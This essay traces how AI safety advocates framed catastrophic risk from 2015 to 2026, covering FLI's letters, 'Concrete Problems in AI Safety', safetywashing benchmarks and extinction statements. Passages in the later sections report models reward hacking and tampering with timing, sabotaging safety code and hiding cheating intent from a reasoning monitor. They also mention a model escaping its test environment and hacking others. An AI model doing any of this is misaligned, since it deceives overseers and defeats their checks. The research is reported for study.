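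But AI progress can change opinions without changing forecasts. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers saw their systems enter products and cause harm. ProPublica reported in May 2016 that software used in criminal sentencing was racially biased, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Either event could have led a researcher to want more safety work. Fairness research grew with little influence from Bostrom or Amodei, which shows how much visible harm alone could motivate research. The answers about Russell's passage also count against the idea that moderation won support only for safety engineering, because concern about his more ambitious argument rose by nearly as much.

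None of these surveys recorded who had read FLI's letter or the 2016 paper, so their results cannot be used to compare researchers whom the message reached with those it missed. In a simple experiment, one group of researchers would read about misbehaving cleaning robots and another about a superintelligence that takes over, and both would then say how much safety research society should fund. Repeating the experiment after a major advance in AI would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the technology.

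For now, the message's influence is easiest to see in the problems people adopted. White House officials copied the paper's list, X endorsed it, and DeepMind built tests from it. AlphaGo's success cannot explain why they all chose side effects and reward hacking. It is much harder to say whether they would have cared about safety at all without the paper, particularly since the workshops, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's AI programme all came before it.

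Governments' views of the long-term concern have tracked AI progress more closely than they have tracked the moderate message. The White House had heard that message in 2016 and still gave superintelligence little weight in policy. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the United States and 27 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

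## What became of the catastrophic-risk case in research

Researchers could work on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without worrying about more powerful systems. As safety research grew, the catastrophic-risk case could fade from it in three ways. Papers could leave it out. The word "safety" could widen to cover any question of reliability. Researchers could pick problems they knew how to solve and neglect the ones that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

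If researchers motivated by extinction risk leave that motive out of their papers, some will still discuss it in interviews or on forums. If the word "safety" has come to cover more kinds of work, a search for safety research will find mostly work that any engineer would want done, and scores on safety tests will rise whenever models become more capable. A drift towards tractable problems is the hardest to prove, because it requires knowing what the same people would otherwise have studied. For example, a statistician who relabels her work on noisy data as safety hasn't reduced the amount of research on deceptive AI if she would never have worked on it.

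### Papers without the motive

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch, then at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at Bengio's institute in Montreal, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The agendas they compared include the 2016 paper, but also MIRI's from 2014, which had "superintelligence" in its title, so the omission was not confined to people trying to win over skeptics. Researchers who already assume the danger can also write an agenda that is mostly about the mathematics.

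They offered four explanations for why papers left out extinction. First, human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any one researcher. Second, computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most research relevant to extinction also helps with smaller problems, so authors explain it in terms of those problems. Fourth, the idea had reached the public as science fiction, which put some academics off. The third and fourth reasons fit the account that advocates moderated their message, but the second would have kept extinction out of papers whatever advocates did.

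Critch and Krueger called the overlap with smaller problems "a feature, not a bug", because it lets people with different concerns work together. They still wrote openly about extinction, which they chose partly because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. The 2016 paper had avoided extreme scenarios altogether, but Critch and Krueger dropped only superintelligence, arguing that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They did not argue that extinction was likely. They went through 29 research directions, giving a scenario for each and noting how the work might backfire. Their report shows that researchers could state the motive in a technical agenda, at least when writing for readers who already had some interest in the subject.

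The connection between the field's research problems and catastrophic risk had not vanished by 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a short history of the field that links side effects to Bostrom's paperclip factory, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios, and scalable oversight to the supervision of superintelligence. People who study the field can still see where its problems came from, but this is little evidence of how many of those working on the problems know or care.

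### How wide "safety" became

The fullest count of what researchers publish under the name "AI safety" comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, finished on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following references to and from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". After reading the papers, they kept 383, or about one in seven, and dropped those that gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

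They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk.

| Rank by number of papers | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted images |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a network reaches its answers |
| 3 | Misspecification of the system | Developers misunderstand what the system is for |
| 4 | Lack of control | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
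| 5 | Unsafe exploration | A robot does damage while learning by trial and error |
| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input to fool the system |
| 7 | Changing conditions | The world stops resembling the training data |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group. Work on misaligned goals also appears in the fourth group, so advocates' concerns were not confined to the smallest. The largest group consists of problems that statisticians would recognise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older safety engineering of aircraft, medicines and software. They think tying it to existential risk drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extreme predictions resist safety measures in general.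 They say they do not want to diminish research on existential risk.

The review's method favours this conclusion, because a search for "robust" returns many papers about noise. The review also acknowledges that it leaves out most preprints and company research, and all discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people argue about catastrophe most openly. It is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers far more than extinction, but it does not show that the meaning of "safety" has broadened over time. It describes the opposite change, in which recent talk of existential risk has narrowed a broad engineering tradition.

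The way safety researchers use the word "safety" suggests that its meaning has not fully widened to include any reduction of harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably accept that definition, but the paper presents evidence that they often speak and act in ways that conflict with it.

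Research on fairness and other social harms has also remained fairly separate from safety research. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. The division is probably less sharp than that figure suggests, since half of the researchers with at least two papers had used both vocabularies. Even so, advocates who feared that safety research would be absorbed into ethics had little reason to worry.

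### Safety scores that rise with capability

A broad definition of safety does more harm to the catastrophic-risk case if researchers also measure safety badly. Companies could then train larger models, report better safety scores and claim progress on a danger they had not reduced. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues named this practice and tested how easily it could happen. Dan Hendrycks, the senior co-author, had also led "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", so the criticism came from inside the safety field.

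They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and combined them with the weights that best captured how the models differed. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The usual formula for *n* models without ties is

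ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places and so do the fourth and fifth. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

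| Test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
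| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so Ren and colleagues considered the first five hard to tell apart from capability tests. The last two fit the catastrophic-risk case better. More capable models were better at recognising what is moral but worse at some kinds of moral behaviour, which resembles Bostrom and Russell's warning that a system could understand what people want and still not do it.

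The correlations are less damning than the name "safetywashing" suggests. A test that mostly tracks capability across different models may still show whether a technique helps one particular model. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a test good. They criticized the theory behind alignment too, listing Russell's argument about variables missing from an objective among "dubious intuitive arguments", because they thought verbal reasoning was a poor way to tell whether research improves safety apart from capability. Christiano's standard of "differential progress" requires measuring that difference.

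Their models are now old, and the results of later tests are more complicated. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, called R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says which were unsafe. Models' overall accuracy correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on how it is scored.

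A program could also beat some real models on R-Judge's official score by calling every record "unsafe". The score combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, such a program scores 2π/(1 + π). With π at 0.527, that is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

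Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Correlations from so few models can be unstable. A trade-off between two safety tests looked strong with seven models (−0.64) but disappeared with 18. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests. Several gave evidence that capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more, which the paper describes as preliminary. It also reports a pattern of agents recognising that an action is unsafe and taking it anyway.

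By 2026, researchers were testing for behaviour much closer to Bostrom's concerns than the 2016 paper had described, which counts against the idea that tractable problems had simply displaced the important ones. Scalable oversight is the best example of displacement. Ren and colleagues say that people increasingly used the term for giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and for improving their mathematics. Mathematics is attractive because researchers can check the answers, but the original problem was how to supervise a system when nobody can check its answers.

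### Whether small and large accidents are the same problem

Advocates could reply that this matters little if long-term dangers are larger instances of present ones. On this view, a robot that covers its camera and a superintelligence that seizes control of its reward have the same fault, and the superintelligence is more dangerous only because it can do more. Fixing the fault in the robot would then also help prevent the catastrophe, whatever the paper's stated motive.

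The reply combines the claim that the same failure recurs as systems become more capable with the claim that the same remedies keep working. Critch and Krueger accepted the first claim for many problems but warned about the second, because a technique that works today and fails on stronger systems could create a false sense of security.

Reward hacking supports the first claim well. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. When the task was to speed up a program, the model found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. This behaviour resembled the covered camera example, but when METR asked the model whether it matched users' intentions, it answered no.

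Later that year, in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a link between small cheating and larger misbehaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with fictional wrongdoers and, in 12% of trials, sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away.

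This is better evidence for the reply than anything available in 2016, because minor reward hacking led to behaviour that resembles the catastrophic kind. However, the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Scalable oversight gives less support to the second claim. In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior" (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model read a stronger model's written reasoning, and the weaker model caught much of the cheating. They then penalised the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it intended to. The penalty made the problem look smaller while making it harder to detect, which is the false security that Critch and Krueger had feared.

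People can also tolerate less failure when the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose agents cheat on 1% of a million jobs and a monitor catches 99% of the cheating, missing 100 cases. The monitor is excellent if each missed case only breaks a vase, but if one of them lets an agent switch the monitor off, nobody gets to improve it for the next million jobs. The mechanism is the same in both situations, but an engineer would need much stronger evidence before using the system in the second.

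Side effects and safe exploration have had less obvious successors. The remedies proposed in 2016 for side effects, such as penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, do not seem to have become central to work on language models. The problem remains, since an agent that deletes a customer's files to free space for its task is making the same kind of mistake as a robot that knocks over a vase while doing its job. Developers are more likely to handle this with permissions and confirmation requests than with a new objective function, though these safeguards depend on the agent respecting them.

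Exploration mattered little for the first chatbots, because only the people rating their answers saw the bad ones during training. It matters more for agents that run programs and use networks while they learn. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, it received a moderate amount of attention before 2023, and most of that work concerned reinforcement learning in simulators. The best-known harm from a system still under development, however, had happened on a public road.

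### What the engineering view left out

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, made the opposite objection to the 2016 paper, that it was too far from the harm AI was already doing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper whose cases all date from before 2020, compared three of the five problems with real failures.

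Their example of a safe exploration problem was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a woman crossing away from a crosswalk. But the car was on the road to gather experience, so everyone involved expected the software to fail sometimes. The human operator who was there to step in was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The official investigation blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

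They drew a similar lesson from a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver could override the car at any time, so it was interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react. A working override is of little use if the product's design encourages people to stop watching.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed customers' viewing records through a contest to improve its recommendations. The 2016 definition of an accident covers harm that the designer did not intend, but a company may know that its product harms other people and decide that the gain is worth it. Raji and Dobbe added harms from the process of building AI, such as low pay for workers who label disturbing material and the collection of millions of faces for facial recognition. No agent in an environment causes these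 harms, so a taxonomy of agents' mistakes does not cover them.

Raji and Dobbe used IBM's Watson as their case study for scalable oversight. A Texas cancer hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so the system was trained on guidelines and published studies. When regulators approved an important new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe thought a better substitute objective might not have helped, and that some tasks do not suit machine learning.

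A defender of the 2016 paper can reply that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out to describe one kind of failure and never said that accidents were the only harm. Better pedestrian detection would also have saved a life in Arizona. Since Raji and Dobbe chose cases that illustrated their point, those cases cannot show how often organisations, rather than algorithms, are the main cause. But their criticism does expose a drawback of the accident frame, which directs attention to what the designer wrote and what the machine learned, so questions about who benefits, who supervises and whether to build the system can seem like someone else's responsibility.

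*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) extended the argument to international policy by responding to the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts had contributed. That report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside bias and unreliability, so the catastrophic-risk case had by then entered a document for governments through the accident frame. Dobbe objects to this frame. He draws on system safety, which studies accidents in software-based systems, and argues that safety belongs to a whole system of machines, people and organisations, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. He also objects to calling harm "unintended" when anyone could have foreseen the malfunction.

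Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can identify all the hazards of a product meant for every use. This position is more radical than anything in the 2016 paper, and it would lead to restrictions that many people worried about extinction would also welcome. The two groups of critics agree that making models behave better is not enough. They disagree about whether the engineers should have paid more attention to future systems that nobody can control or to present companies that nobody holds accountable.

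### What advocates said among themselves

If papers often left out the motive, new researchers had to learn it somewhere else. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies how they learned it. Ahmed and colleagues trace the field's epistemic culture, meaning its habits for deciding what counts as knowledge, to the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They describe four ways this culture spread: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, prize competitions, and research papers, the only normal academic channel of the four.

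A Princeton CITP notice for a talk on the same research says that the culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and that its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. The account is critical, but it is evidence against the idea that the catastrophic-risk case was diluted. A student could hear about reward hacking as a technical problem at a conference and read the argument about extinction on a forum the same evening. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that people who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One such strength is criticism from people who do not share the premises.

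The arrangement also raises a question of honesty. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, presented itself to the public as a campaign against global poverty, while its leaders and most committed members cared most about AI and the long-term future. She followed the movement's online discussions for four years and analysed 4,836 documents. Phrases such as "doing good", she says, helped move recruits gradually from an interest in bed nets to a concern with existential risk.

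Some of her examples are hard to explain any other way. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. Another organiser said in 2018 that their fundraising group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

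The best reply to Gleiberman starts from her own evidence. She used only public material and describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", so she does not show that leaders said one thing in public and another in private. She also accepts that they sincerely believed they were doing good. The poverty work was real and raised hundreds of millions of dollars for purposes such as bed nets. Members of a movement that asks how to do the most good can reach different answers from different assumptions, and they may change their minds. But publishing something on a forum is not the same as telling donors, because a person who reads one popular book about poverty has no reason to search the forum.

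Gleiberman was writing about charity, and her argument applies only partly to machine learning papers. The 2016 paper resembles the case she describes in that Google promoted it as work on reliability and Open Philanthropy promoted it as work on catastrophic risk. But bed nets do nothing to reduce risk from AI, whereas research on reward hacking may reduce both small accidents and large ones. If it does, both descriptions of the paper were true, but if the remedies stop working on more capable systems, only the claim about reliability was true.

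## The return to explicit warnings of extinction

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. FLI had kept the word "extinction" out of its 2015 letter, and many advocates continued to avoid it because they thought they would lose credibility by using it. The reaction to the 2023 statement is only a rough test of that belief, because AI had changed so much by then.

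### From "potential pitfalls" to extinction

The Future of Life Institute published its first blunt letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in late March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. It asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it did not mention extinction, and the same passage raised concerns about propaganda and jobs. Its first footnote cites Bostrom's book alongside a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who criticize the harm that language models already do. The letter also kept some vocabulary from the moderate years, asking for systems that were "robust" and "aligned".

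Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, contrasted this letter with the upbeat one from Puerto Rico. Anthony Aguirre of FLI, who attended the 2015 conference and helped draft the new letter, told him, "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another." News coverage had changed less. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

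Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the signatories. IT Brew (2023) noted that LeCun did not sign, and neither did any leader of his employer, Meta.

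| Statement | Harm named | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research | AI researchers first, including LeCun, with Musk and Hawking far down the list |
| FLI, March 2023 | "Loss of control of our civilization" | A pause of at least six months | Musk, Wozniak and, in time, more than 31,000 others |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | Make it a "global priority" | More than 350, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories |
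| FLI, October 2025 | "Potential human extinction", in the preamble | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with politicians, clergy and actors |

The people who ran AI companies signed the statement that described the worst danger and made the smallest request. They could agree that extinction deserved priority and keep building AI, because the statement's single sentence contains no date, policy or call to slow down. The pause letter was vaguer about the danger but called for much more. FLI did not combine an explicit warning with a strong demand until its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025.

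Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates among the signatories, but no head of a large AI laboratory. One of the laureates, Frank Wilczek, had co-written Hawking's first warning in 2014. FLI had once tried to replace celebrities with researchers, but now it used both. Bloomberg put the celebrity first in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The organisers had a reason to want a broad range of signatories. They aimed "to create common knowledge" of how many people opposed a rush to superintelligence, according to the preamble reproduced in *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000.

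Signatories interpreted even this text differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% must include people who simply wanted ordinary regulation, so Tegmark overstated the poll's findings, much as Etzioni had overstated those of his own survey in 2016.

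### What the signatories lost

After the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A chief executive who warns that his product could kill everyone may also be advertising how powerful it is, or inviting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This suspicion damaged advocates' credibility in a different way from the one they had feared in 2015, when they worried about sounding silly. It fits company executives better than Russell and Bengio, who worked at universities, or Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely.

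Others thought extinction was getting too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that condemned "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and a *Washington Post* article whose sources thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. The paper also mentions that officials had been discussing the same risks in the White House and at 10 Downing Street.

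The best-known signatories did not lose their standing either. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for much older work, and Bengio later chaired the International AI Safety Report. But both were among the most cited scientists alive before they signed. A doctoral student who talked about extinction in a job interview might have fared much worse.

### The case that moderation had gone on too long

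Some advocates thought the warnings of 2023 had not gone nearly far enough. MIRI (2024) announced that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and would say so bluntly. It wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can voice without seeming extreme, rather than shift it.

MIRI argued that legislators, who work by compromise, would weaken a bill meant to prevent extinction unless they understood its purpose. A politician who had heard only about bias and unreliable software would have no reason to vote for an international shutdown. A milder message could therefore work for people who wanted milder measures, but not for MIRI. MIRI added that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version", and that audiences notice when someone is managing them.

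MIRI accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term". It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts, the people FLI had invited to San Juan, and did not think it had to. One of its staff wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not." A reader who replied to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the LessWrong forum attacked MIRI's credibility, objecting that Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting how AI would progress. Softer language would not have answered that objection, because it did not stem from MIRI's bluntness.

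Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accused other advocates of cowardice the following year. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares objected to what advocates said rather than how politely they said it, and he acknowledged that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

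Soares's most instructive example is his unresolved disagreement with a friend over why SB 1047 failed. The California bill, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction, but they were not. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if they had watered it down further. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America behind China, while J.D. Vance said it would protect big companies from competition. To Soares, this showed that politicians had taken the danger for an ordinary dispute about a growing industry. He also thought it looked "fishy" to ask for annual reports while believing that everyone might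 die.

Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both views, but Governor Gavin Newsom's own explanation doesn't support either very well. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Neither blunter nor softer language would have resolved that objection, which was about the bill's design.

Soares had better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Yudkowsky in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so a system can end up with goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone as a by-product of pursuing them. This is more pessimistic than the 2016 account, in which an engineer writes the wrong objective, because even the right objective would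 not determine the system's goals.

Before publication, the two men asked for endorsements. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares's friend from SB 1047 found the list surprising. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who worked in AI declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private was yet willing to do so publicly. Politicians evidently still thought it risky to be associated with the claim, even when they found it persuasive.

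### Amodei's case for restraint

Amodei had signed the extinction statement, but he later criticized the people who talked about extinction most. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI. He urged readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. When worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He thought they had used off-putting language and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

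In the 2016 interview that Conn arranged, he wanted researchers to stick to present-day systems "for now". By 2026 he was himself writing at length about dangers to humanity, though he still objected to claiming more than the evidence supports.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur to lower the status of anyone much more worried than he was. Mowshowitz also objected to Amodei blaming pessimists for the political backlash against AI safety. Soares's quotations give this objection some support, because Cruz and Vance cited competition with China and the power of big companies, not the tone of the people warning about extinction. Their arguments suggest that the backlash had other causes, though two politicians don't represent all of it.

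Although Amodei advocated sober language, he made a strong demand in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that month that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation, and that Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. His proposal was something like what FLI's pause letter had demanded three years earlier.

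### Experiments on messages

The *Nature* editorial reflected a common fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction and similar catastrophes, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious these would be.

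| Effect of reading the catastrophe headlines on | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms if they happen | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results with an asterisk remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The headlines modestly raised concern about existential risk. An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing.

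The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance after the correction. In the larger June experiment, there was a small change in the other direction. People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and they do not show how a minister or funder would divide a fixed budget between present and existential harms.

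Campaigners face a different problem, which is that people can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

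Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and overlook dangers unlike any they have experienced. They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and that many had their own memories of bombed cities.

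Their method only compares messages with each other, so it cannot show that an extinction message fails on its own. Ten people might all find four messages persuasive and still have to choose one as the least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The four co-authors worked for organisations involved in advocacy, campaigning or policy, but that alone is no reason to doubt the ranking.

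Extinction messages are more persuasive when people don't see competing messages. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, each saw a media item about extinction risk from AI. Afterwards, between 26% and 64% of each group gave a higher estimate of the danger, depending on the item. With only 50 people in a group, the margin of error for each percentage is up to about 14 points. The study also counted every rise as an effect, so random changes in people's answers would raise these percentages.

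*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even stronger response at a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI among 89 attendees was 70%. However, people who attend such an event are not typical voters.

By the summer of 2026, campaigners were looking for ways to use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August, who rated messages as they heard them. The sequence that worked with all the groups began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to that July's incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. This is close to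 the gradual method preferred in the Oxford post on silliness, which was written before there was such an incident to cite. The focus groups were too few and too small to show how large the effect would be among voters.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the person giving the warning. Their results show that the public will listen to talk of extinction, though it reacts more readily to other things. But they leave open whether researchers who talk about extinction lose their colleagues' respect, as advocates had feared in 2015.

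### Earlier moderation or AI progress

The years of moderate messaging may have built the standing that made the 2023 statement credible. Six of the 15 signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's press release (Russell, Norvig, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever) had also been listed among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, and Amodei had led the 2016 paper on accidents. Hawking's warning about the end of the human race was at least as stark, but he made it without a similar group of AI researchers.

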